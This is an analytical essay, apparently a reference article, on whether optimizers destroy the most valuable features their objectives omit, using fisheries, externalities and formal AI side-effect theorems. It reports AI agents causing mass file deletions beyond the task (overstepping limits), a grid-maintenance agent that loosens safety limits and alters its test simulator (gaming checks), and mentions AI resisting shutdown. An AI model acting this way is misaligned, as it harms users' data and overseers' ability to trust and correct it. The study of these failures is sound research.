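# Do optimizers degrade the most valuable things their objectives ignore? Evidence from fisheries and from AI side effects

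## What does it mean for an objective to leave something out?

A fishing crew is paid by the weight of the fish it lands. Many of those fish would have gone on to lay eggs, but the loss of those eggs doesn't affect the crew's pay. The crew is an optimizer, meaning a person, organisation or machine that works to raise some quantity, and the quantity it raises covers only part of what people want from the sea. Economists have studied this kind of problem for about a century. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, took it up in the 2010s, because people who build an AI system have to give it something to increase and usually leave things out.

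It is natural to conclude that the eggs will be harmed. Separate evidence is needed to show that the most valuable omitted things, such as the biggest spawners or the one file without a copy, are harmed most. A few terms help to distinguish these two claims.

An *objective* is the quantity that somebody builds or pays an optimizer to increase. For the crew, it is landed weight. *True utility* is everything the people affected care about, here including this year's catch, later catches, the animals that feed on the fish, and anything else people value in the stock. Nobody has to be able to write true utility down, and Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it is presumably too complicated for that, which is why people use simpler measures, such as step counts in place of health. The eggs are an *unpriced feature* because they have value, but the objective neither rewards the crew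 for them nor penalizes their loss. An *instance* is one unit that carries the feature, here one fish. A *side effect* is a change to the surroundings that the objective did not call for, such as fewer eggs next spring. The catch is not a side effect, because it is what the crew set out to get.

The same terms apply when a user asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating a computer, to tidy a disk. The objective is free space, or a folder that looks clean. The unpriced feature is content that the owner would miss, each file is an instance, and deleting files nobody mentioned is a side effect. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examined 437 changes to harmless requests that had led one model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to behave harmfully. In 100 of them, the request stressed a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and the agent switched from preserving files to deleting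 them. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that he had asked it to remove unnecessary files from one project folder, but it began deleting files across the whole C: drive and about 700 GB was lost.

Some such deletions come from an agent's mistaken beliefs rather than a gap in its objective. In September 2026 a developer reported, in a Reddit post since deleted, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had destroyed live files, 48,218 of them according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment and, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, mistook links to other locations for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for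 Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, would probably exclude this case, because they count only the side effects that would remain if the agent could find the best possible policy for its reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) uses a wider definition, under which an agent with a legitimate objective can still cause side effects through ignorance. The two causes overlap, because an agent whose objective penalized wrong deletions would have had a reason to check where the folders led.

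### The comparison with externalities

Economists would call the crew's effect on everyone else an externality, which Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, describes as an effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. A polluter weighs its own costs and ignores those it puts on its neighbours, so the cost to society exceeds the private cost and the polluter produces too much. Arthur Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm. Ronald Coase pointed to bargaining among the people affected, which needs clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no hidden information. Fish stocks meet those conditions badly, and Helbling lists them among the environmental goods that lack well-defined property rights. A Pigouvian tax would, in effect, add the lost eggs to the crew's objective. How well it did so would depend on how closely the tax matched the eggs lost with each fish.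 A flat charge per kilogram reflects the eggs of an average fish and gives the crew no extra reason to spare an exceptional one.

Fisheries economists make a related distinction between two ways a crew affects other crews. It raises their costs by leaving fewer fish. The mesh of its nets also affects them, because it influences which fish are caught as well as how many, and so the sizes of the fish that remain and how the stock grows.

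AI researchers have borrowed the comparison. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding "negative externalities", and add that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. As the agents divert more, an economy-wide loss of production becomes more likely, and private investors may not take its full cost into account.

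The fit is imperfect, though, because an externality falls on an outsider, and the person who loses files to a tidying agent is often the person who gave it the job. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct alignment, whether a system serves its operator, from social alignment, which also counts the harms and benefits to everyone else. The deleted files are a failure of direct alignment, while the lost eggs are mostly a failure of social alignment, since much of the harm falls on other crews and later years.

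### Neglect, depletion and selective loss

People who worry about omitted features tend to run three claims together.

Under *neglect*, an omitted feature gets no protection. In the standard case, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the vase doesn't affect its reward and even a tiny saving of time favours the direct path. A vase in the corner would survive, but the robot would be neglecting it just as much. An experimenter can test for neglect by putting something valuable in an agent's path and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Records of unauthorised changes are weaker evidence of neglect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as changes an agent makes during a benign task beyond what the user authorised, and found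 some in 15.2 percent of runs on office tasks.

*Depletion* is the stronger claim that the optimizer drives the omitted feature down because the feature uses resources that the objective can use. Neth's example is a university department that measures its success by counting publications. Researchers have limited time, and hours spent making a paper original or important are hours taken from the next paper, so originality falls as the department pushes harder on the count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formally modeled this situation, with many sources of value competing under one resource limit, and proved results about what happens to the omitted ones. To show depletion in the field, researchers would have to show that the feature declines as optimization continues, by more than it would have declined anyway. A fall in egg numbers during a run of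 cold winters would not be enough. They would also have to trace the resource and show that it went to the objective.

Loss is selective when the most valuable instances go first or fastest, and a total can't show whether that happened. Suppose a disk holds 1,000 files, 50 of which matter a great deal, and an agent deletes 200. Random deletion would remove about 10 of the 50. If 40 of them are gone, the loss was selective. If only 2 are gone, the agent mostly spared the valuable files. A test therefore needs a value for each instance, set before the damage, and a count of what survived as well as what was lost. Most records of AI damage lack this information. *Task Success Is Not Enough* scores whether the user authorised a change and whether outsiders could see it, but doesn't estimate how much harm the change did, so an extra comment on a support ticket and the cancellation of a whole series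 of meetings both count as violations.

None of these claims implies the next. An optimizer can neglect a feature without affecting it, or deplete it evenly, removing good and bad instances at the same rate. Selective loss can also occur with little depletion, as when a fishery takes a small share of the stock but nearly all the largest fish. Neglect alone would suggest that losses are unrelated to value, since an agent indifferent to a feature has no reason to seek out its best instances. Something else has to link an instance's value to its chance of removal. If depletion continues until nothing is left, selectivity affects only the order in which instances are lost.

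### How the idea entered AI safety

The best-known statement of the worry is *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short reply by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published in November 2014. Lanier had argued that fears of machines taking over are a mythology that distracts from practical problems. Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the tales of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, stories in which someone gets exactly what they asked for.

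Russell's remark claims less than people sometimes take from it. He wrote "often", and an extreme value can be high as well as low. Most importantly, his variables are whole features, such as the number of eggs or the amount of free space, and he made no claim about which instances of a feature are lost first. The remark comes closest to describing depletion. Neth treats it as the intuition behind a two-step argument that maximizing a partial objective is bad: doing so drives the omitted features to their minimum, and that outcome is bad. He accepts the first step within the formal model but asks what could justify the second, since the partial objective and true utility sometimes reach their maximum together.

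An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, disputes the remark from another side. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10, efficient ones 15, innovative ones 30, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and conquest of the world 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximizes widgets without limit has a reason to go all the way, and other variables will then take extreme values. An AI whose target is 15 seems to have no such reason. The post goes on to find one. Let v be the number of widgets and let the AI's score be −(v − 15)². When chance events disturb production, the expected score is

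E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary efficient work satisfies the last term. The variance term still rewards the AI for making output unusually steady, which can require excess capacity or control over suppliers. Similarly, a fishing crew ordered to land exactly 15 tonnes every week, whatever the weather, would have a use for spare boats. A modest target therefore weakens the argument that depletion will occur, but doesn't refute it.

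Two years after Russell's remark, Amodei and colleagues listed "avoiding negative side effects" among five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. They traced two of the five to a wrong objective, this one and reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent meets the letter of its objective in a way the designer never wanted, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. An agent that causes side effects may do the job properly but break something else, such as a vase, on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a room that might be broken. The designer's intent is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Amodei and colleagues credited an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and suggested general remedies, including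 a penalty for any change to the environment.

They also gave a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average: people have arranged the world partly to suit themselves, so a disturbance tends to move it away from what they want. This is plausible, but it concerns only the average, so it gives no reason to think that the robot hits the good vase before the cheap one. Lindner and colleagues come a little closer to that question when they write that some side effects are worse than others. They contrast an agent whose movements slightly alter the weather, which hardly matters, with one that sets off a hurricane. This comparison ranks kinds of effect, but it doesn't show whether, within one kind, the more valuable things suffer more damage.

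Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later connected the problem to economic research on incomplete contracts. These agreements don't cover every circumstance because the parties overlooked something, could not enforce a term, or would have needed too much time or money to think it through and draft it. Pay by weight and "tidy my disk" are both incomplete contracts.

### Most valuable by what measure

"The most valuable things" has at least three meanings, and an optimizer may destroy what is most valuable by one measure while sparing what is most valuable by another. Suppose a disk holds the following items, with invented values for what the owner would pay to keep each one.

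| On the disk | Size | Value per file | Value per GB | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 video recording | 100 GB | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1 thesis | 0.001 GB | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 photographs | 100 GB | 1 | 500 | 50,000 |

The video is the most valuable single file, the thesis is by far the most valuable per gigabyte of the space the agent is trying to free, and the photographs are worth the most in total. Suppose the agent is asked to free 100 GB and starts with the largest file, which is the video. No other way of freeing that much space loses less value. It is correct to report this as selective loss when counting per file, and also correct to report that the agent gave up the least valuable material first when counting per gigabyte. The result also depends on the objective. An agent that scores by how few files remain has as much reason to delete the thesis as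 any single photograph.

Losing a file does little harm if there is a good backup, whatever the file contains. According to SC Media UK, the Claude Code incident was so damaging partly because it also corrupted the project's Git database, which stores earlier versions, and left the file history unrecoverable.

For the fishing crew, the three measures are eggs per fish, eggs per kilogram landed, and the total eggs laid by a size class. A large female may lay more eggs than a small one simply because she is larger. If egg output rose exactly in step with body weight, a tonne of large fish would lay as many eggs as a tonne of small ones, and a crew that took only large fish would cause a selective loss per fish but none per kilogram. Whether there is a selective loss per kilogram therefore depends on how egg output grows with size. The total also depends on how many fish are in each size class.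 Middle-sized fish may be so numerous that they lay most of the eggs, in which case a fishery could remove all the largest fish and leave most of the spawning intact, or destroy most of the spawning without catching any of the largest fish.

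## What has been proved about the features an objective omits?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under assumptions that are easy to list, an optimizer depletes whatever its objective omits. Much of the later formal work extends or challenges their model.

### The model and its first theorem

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, with higher numbers better. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A cost function measures how much of some limited resource a state uses, and states that use too much are not feasible. Cost and true utility both rise with every feature. The objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a proxy, covers only some of the features and rises with each one it covers. The optimizer starts from some feasible state and moves continuously through others, along a route the model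 does not specify, pushing the objective towards the highest value it can reach.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the objective covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true utility of 16. As the system favours revenue and engagement, true utility can rise to 20, with all four features at 5. The objective is only 10 at that point, and if diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the system can raise it to about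 14.1 by eliminating both. True utility is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair of features the designers might have chosen eventually led to a loss.

By their first theorem, if the optimizer settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. If diversity were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave the objective unchanged, because the objective ignores diversity, and would free resources that could be used to raise revenue a little. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the system could not have reached its maximum. Russell wrote that omitted variables often go to extreme values. Under these assumptions, they always go to their lowest values.

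The proof assumes that reducing an omitted feature frees resources, so it doesn't apply to a feature that takes no resources to keep, such as a vase in the corner of a room. The assumption holds for a file on a full disk, because deleting it frees space, and for a spawning fish, because her weight counts for the crew only once they land her.

Neth points out that the proof requires the objective to rise with the features it covers, but doesn't require the same of true utility. The proof therefore also applies to an objective that people use only because it tends to go along with something they value. For example, if test scores and learning compete for the same classroom hours, a school that maximizes scores will end with learning at its lowest possible level, however closely the two moved together before.

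### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum can be the best outcome. In one of Neth's examples, two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Optimizing for y alone moves all resources from x to y, which also maximizes true utility because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem needs a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, that excludes such cases. For every level of true utility u, the set of states that are worth at least u and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then either exhausts the resources or brings true utility below u. Diminishing returns can ensure this. For example, it is enough that resource use and benefits both add up across features, that each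 extra unit of a feature uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

Optimization is *u-costly* if it is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower in the long run. The second theorem shows that Compactness holds exactly when optimization is u-costly for every u, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. The proof that Compactness makes optimization u-costly resembles the proof of the first theorem. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one scores highest on the objective. Lowering an omitted feature of that state a little and raising a covered one gives a new state that scores higher than any state worth at least u. Once the optimizer reaches such scores, true utility must therefore be below u.

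### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that Compactness explains why partial objectives do harm. His main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Optimizing for happiness alone ends with beauty at 0 and happiness at log₂ 19, for a true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss only if the starting state had a higher true utility.

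| Start (happiness, beauty) | True utility at the start | After spending only spare resources | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The third column assumes that the optimizer raises happiness as far as it can before it takes anything from beauty, which the model allows but doesn't require. From (3, 3), people end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. From (2, 2), they end up slightly better off, although stopping halfway would have been much better. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. People who start from (2, 2) avoid a loss because beauty can't fall below 0, which limits the damage. If the floor were −1, the end state would be worth about 3.29, and they would lose too. The second theorem guarantees harm only when floors are low enough, and it doesn't show that real floors are.

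The Compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If true utility can never fall below some level, the set that must be bounded includes every state within the cost limit. That set is unbounded, because the condition ignores the floors of the features. Neth illustrates the problem by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze the utility in his example into the range between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the optimizer still ends in the same corner, but Compactness now fails. He argues that partial objectives can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

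Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. The first theorem shows that the optimizer leaves all omitted features at their floors, so under Minimal Balance it can't end in a best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing. His example satisfies the condition from either start, since beauty is 3.32 in the best state.

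*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is now above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. Combined with the first theorem, it implies that optimization eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. It holds when the starting state is (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails when it is (2, 2). Unlike Compactness, it depends only on how people rank states, not on the numbers they attach to them, so the S-shaped curve makes no difference.

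Neth also measures the loss against both the best feasible state and the starting state. The optimizer in his example ends about 2.4 below the best feasible state. Compared with the starting state, it loses 1.75 if it starts at (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The comparison with the best state shows how much people could gain by finding out what they really want and optimizing that instead.

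Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since its premises are that the present is better than any world without a certain feature and that the optimizer will remove that feature. It is still useful for showing what a critic of a particular objective has to establish. For an agent told to maximize free disk space, the first premise is easy to check, because an untidy disk is better than one that has lost every file the owner would miss. It is harder to establish that the agent will keep deleting files until that happens.

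### Updating the objective along the way

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the optimizer to hold every omitted feature constant. Any gain on a suitably written objective would then be a real gain. They add that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of features, which is the problem impact penalties try to solve.

Their other remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This gives no guarantee if the machine may be wasteful, since it could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain on the objective, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from omitted features only what it needs for the covered ones. The person then chooses what to cover by *sensitivity*, which is the extra true utility from a little more of a feature, divided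 by its extra cost:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

If the objective covers the features with the highest sensitivities, small efficient improvements in the objective also improve true utility, because resources move from where they do less good to where they do more. The sensitivities change as the state changes, so the person has to update the objective before the machine has moved too far. In a stronger version, the objective covers the most and the least sensitive features, and the machine holds all others constant. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state.

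In Neth's example, suppose the optimizer has reached (4, 2). Another unit of happiness takes four times the resources of another unit of beauty, and both are worth the same, so beauty is four times as sensitive. Continuing to optimize only for happiness would make things worse. A person who knew the sensitivities would let the optimizer trade happiness for beauty until both reached 3.32.

Neth replies that the remedy requires people to measure what they were assumed unable to measure. Any feature may need to enter the objective at some point, so they must be able to measure all of them. They must also be able to measure true utility, because sensitivity is defined by changes in it. If they could do both, they would hardly need a partial objective. The stronger version also depends on Compactness and on holding constant features that perhaps nobody is observing.

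Neth suggests a more modest approach called "chill optimization": pursue the best objective available, stop when things start getting worse, and try to write a better one. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed and true utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. In a fishery, for example, the loss of this spring's eggs shows up in catches years later. An AI system might also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks that problem is easier to solve than writing a perfect objective for every state.

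### When a flawed objective leads to catastrophe

An objective can also go wrong by including every feature but weighing them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives. It proves that for any state in which no feature can be raised without lowering another, some objective that rises with every feature leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to that state. The worst of these states can be very bad. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

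The same thing happens in Neth's example. Suppose the objective is x + 0.05y, so that beauty counts for a twentieth as much as happiness. The optimizer still ends with beauty at 0, because near that corner adding a unit of beauty lowers happiness by about a nineteenth of a unit, which is more than the twentieth that the beauty adds to the objective. Including a feature in the objective can therefore make no difference if its weight is too low.

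Another of their theorems shows that an objective can agree closely with true utility almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible state, however small the permitted disagreement. They construct such an objective by adding a very thin spike to true utility at its lowest point. They call this objective unnatural and stress that they prove only that such objectives exist. To say how likely one is, they would need to know which objectives training tends to produce.

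In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns how its environment works. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of an agent that acts with no knowledge and does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower level is that of a highly capable agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to human wishes. This agent typically does far worse because it has the skill to rearrange the world.

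They prove that an objective that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as the result of optimizing an unrelated objective gets closer to worthless. Roughly, D reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/p the number of safe outcomes the objective must identify in case most turn out to be impossible. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the objective might need millions or billions of them.

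The conclusion depends heavily on those estimates. With an invented p of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and an unrelated objective that yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte, which a modest data set could hold. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the minimum can still be prohibitively large. People's judgements about similar cases are probably more connected than that, so the result is more useful as a warning about fixed objectives and very capable agents than as an estimate of the risk from a particular system.

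Their example of such a failure is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent could not have done.

Less capability can therefore help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits of information designers can supply, some objective within that limit, optimized at some level of pressure, does better than acting with no knowledge. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires that some uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others, so a little information can favour the better ones. In practice, developers limit pressure by keeping a trained model close to the model it started from or by stopping training early.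 The law doesn't specify the right level of pressure, and it gives no guarantee for an objective that designers have already chosen. In the table above, the optimizer that starts from (2, 2) likewise does most good if it stops when spare resources run out.

A result can be worse than doing nothing without being a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for measuring how bad a result is. The scale runs from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a player had been building a city. In the paper's simple grid world, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would have destroyed half the value people would have had without it. Breaking a vase would lower the value only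 slightly. Because the scale measures only total value, it can't show whether a loss fell more heavily on some features than others.

### Which omitted features fall first

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a partial account of how losses divide among omitted features, using a model in which effort is limited instead of resources. An AI agent spreads its effort over several qualities of its work, only some of which its evaluators check. Because the agent partly shares its designer's aims, it doesn't abandon the unchecked qualities entirely. It gives each of them the designer's weight multiplied by the same fraction, 1 − λ, where λ is the degree to which evaluation drives its behaviour.

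Suppose there are two unchecked qualities, one worth twice as much as the other, and one checked quality that the evaluators overvalue. With the following invented weights, and with quality growing as the square root of effort, the agent divides 100 units of effort like this:

| Quality | Designer's weight | Evaluators' weight | Best effort | Agent's effort (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 1 | 3 | 16.7 | 76.2 |
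| Unchecked, ordinary | 1 | none | 16.7 | 4.8 |
| Unchecked, valuable | 2 | none | 66.7 | 19.0 |

Both unchecked qualities lose 71 percent of the effort they should have received. The more valuable one loses more units of effort because it should have received more. Wang and Huang thus prove that agents underinvest in the qualities evaluators miss, but don't neglect the more valuable ones at a higher rate. They also argue that the unchecked share grows as agents gain tools, because the number of possible tool interactions grows faster than evaluators can add checks.

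Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is less informative on this point because it determines the optimizer's final state but not the path to it. In their website example, diversity could reach zero before well-being fell at all, or well-being could fall first, and the final state would be the same. Neth notes that the speed of any decline can't be inferred without further assumptions about the path.

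These models also don't distinguish between instances of a feature. Someone could extend the first theorem by treating the surviving content of each file on a disk as a separate feature. An agent that maximized free space would then eventually delete every file the objective omitted, including both a thesis and duplicate downloads. Fishing crews and tidying agents usually stop before removing everything. Which instances they have removed by then depends on how much the objective gains from each removal, and none of these theorems specifies that gain.

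## What decides which instances are lost first?

If an optimizer stops before removing every instance, and the survivors are worth less on average than the original group, then it removed the more valuable ones at a higher rate. A short formula from evolutionary biology gives the size of the drop in average value.

### A test for selective loss

Let v be the unpriced value of an instance, such as the eggs a fish would go on to lay, and let h be the probability that the optimizer removes it. Both vary from instance to instance. Write E for an average over all the instances present at the start. An instance survives with probability 1 − h, so the mean value of the survivors is E[(1 − h)v] divided by 1 − E[h]. Subtracting the original mean, E[v], leaves

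change in mean value = −Cov(h, v) / (1 − E[h]),

where Cov(h, v) = E[hv] − E[h]E[v].

The covariance is positive when instances of above-average value tend to have an above-average chance of removal. The denominator is the share of instances that survive, so if any survive, the sign of the change depends only on the covariance. Loss is selective only if the covariance is positive. When we know which instances were removed, h is 1 or 0 for each instance and the formula is exact. When h is a probability, the formula is a good approximation for a large group.

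Suppose a stock contains 60 fish worth 1 each, 30 worth 3 and 10 worth 10. These 100 fish have a total value of 250 and a mean value of 2.50. A fishery removes 6 of the fish worth 1 (10 percent), 9 of those worth 3 (30 percent) and 8 of those worth 10 (80 percent). The count falls by 23 percent, total value by 45 percent, and mean value from 2.50 to 1.78. The formula gives the same drop in mean value. E[hv] is 1.13 and E[h]E[v] is 0.23 × 2.50 = 0.575, so the covariance is 0.555, and dividing it by 0.77 gives 0.72.

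The share of total value lost is E[h] + Cov(h, v)/E[v], which here is 0.23 + 0.22 = 0.45. A fishery that took 23 percent of every group would have destroyed 23 percent of the value. The other 22 percentage points, the covariance term, came from which fish this fishery took.

Other removal rates, applied to the same 100 fish, give different results:

| Removal of fish worth 1, 3 and 10 | Covariance | Fall in count | Fall in total value | Mean value of survivors |
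|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.555 | 23% | 45% | 1.78 |
| 23%, 23%, 23% | 0 | 23% | 23% | 2.50 |
| 20%, 20%, 10% | −0.075 | 19% | 16% | 2.59 |
| 10%, 60%, 10% | 0.075 | 25% | 28% | 2.40 |

In the last row, the covariance is positive even though the ten best fish are as safe as the worst ones and the fishery is depleting those of middling value. A positive covariance means only that value and removal tend to go together across the whole group. Showing that the very best instances go first also requires comparing removal rates class by class.

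The result also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose the fish worth 1, 3 and 10 weigh 1, 2 and 5 kilograms. The fishery in the top row then lands 64 of 170 kilograms, which is 38 percent of the weight and 45 percent of the value. The loss is still selective when measured by weight, but the gap is about 8 points instead of 22.

The formula is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price derived to describe how a trait's average changes as a population reproduces. The full equation has another term for changes in the instances themselves. Whether the next generation inherits the change is a separate question. Ecologists have used the equation to ask whether the species a community lost contributed more or less to its function than the average species. *Species richness and identity both determine the biomass of global reef fish* recounts that Fox, and later Fox and Kerr,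 modified the equation to split the difference in function between two communities into parts.

The selection term covers only the immediate loss, and survivors sometimes make up for part of it. *Compensatory responses can alter the form of the biodiversity–function relation curve* describes experiments in which the response of the surviving species could fundamentally alter the consequences of an extinction. The strength of this response depended on the order in which species disappeared and on how many remained. The response mattered less in communities dominated by a few species, as natural communities are. A fishery that removes the biggest spawners might therefore lose fewer eggs in the long run than the covariance suggests, if the remaining fish grow faster on the leftover food.

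The formula does not explain why the covariance should be positive when the optimizer is indifferent to v. An instance's value can become linked to its chance of removal in at least three ways.

### One trait that serves two purposes

The simplest reason more valuable instances tend to be lost first is that one trait raises both the gain to the objective and the value the objective ignores. A crew's pay depends on the weight of its catch, and a heavy fish usually lays more eggs than a light one. If a fish's chance of capture depends only on its weight and rises with it, and average egg output also rises with weight, then the covariance between chance of capture and egg output must be positive, even if the crew knows nothing about eggs.

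If the chance of removal rises in a straight line with weight w, so that h = c + kw, then

Cov(h, v) = k × Cov(w, v).

A researcher can therefore measure two things separately: how steeply removal rises with weight, and how closely value follows weight. The first relation fails if a net lets the largest fish escape, because the chance of capture then falls among the heaviest fish. The second can fail on a computer disk, where file size determines how much space a deletion frees but may have little to do with value. A large file may be an irreplaceable recording or a temporary copy that some program failed to delete. An agent that deletes the largest files first would cause selective loss on one person's disk and usefully free space on another's.

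### Things that already hold many resources

People spend money, space and attention on what they care about, so many of the resources an optimizer needs will be tied up in things that people value. Amodei and colleagues used a related idea to argue that disturbances tend to be harmful, and other AI researchers have used it to infer people's preferences from the state of the world. The derivation below, which applies the idea to the order of loss, is this reference's own.

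Suppose people value three features, x, a and b, and true utility is

ln x + ln a + ln b.

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a feature adds less than the one before. A unit of a takes four units of some resource, a unit of x or b takes one, and 12 units are available:

x + 4a + b = 12.

If people have divided the resource as well as they can, the last bit of it does equal good in every use, since otherwise they could gain by moving some. So 1/x = 1/(4a) = 1/b, which gives x = 4, a = 1 and b = 4. Each feature then takes up 4 units of the resource, but one unit of a takes up four times as much as one unit of b.

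Now an optimizer arrives whose objective covers only x. To raise x, it has to free resources from a or b.

| Removed | Resource freed | Utility lost | Utility lost per unit of resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of a | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 of b | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.253 |

Removing 0.1 of a frees four times as much as removing 0.1 of b. If every removal takes the same effort, the optimizer does better by starting with a. Each of those removals also reduces people's utility by about four times as much, so the most valuable units are lost first when losses are counted in units of the features.

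The selectivity almost vanishes when losses are counted per unit of resource, as the last column shows. Taking 0.4 units of resource from either a or b cuts it by a tenth and causes a loss of 0.105. This route therefore supports the claim that an optimizer takes the most valuable instances first, but not the stronger claim that it destroys more value per unit of resource than an even-handed optimizer would.

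The optimizer uses the 0.4 units freed from a to raise x from 4 to 4.4, which adds 0.095 to true utility and leaves a net loss of only 0.010. Small diversions do little net harm near the best division of resources. The harm grows as the optimizer diverts more, and under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions the optimizer would eventually push both a and b to their minimum values.

All of this assumes that people divided the resource well. Suppose instead that they had put too much into a, with x = 4, a = 1.5 and b = 2. Removing 0.1 of a would still free four times as much resource as removing 0.1 of b, but each unit of resource taken from a would reduce utility by only a third as much as a unit taken from b. An optimizer that took the resource from a would then be taking it from where it did the least good, like one that freed disk space by deleting forgotten downloads.

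Many valuable things also come in one piece, and the argument is weaker for them. A careful owner keeps a file only if it is worth at least the space it occupies, so a 100 GB recording that such an owner has kept must be worth a fair amount. But a tiny file could be worth almost nothing or, like a thesis, a great deal. The argument also needs an owner who decides how much to put into each thing. Nobody decided how much food a large spawning fish should get, so if large fish in a wild stock are especially valuable, the explanation has to come from their biology.

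### Resources that help with almost any goal

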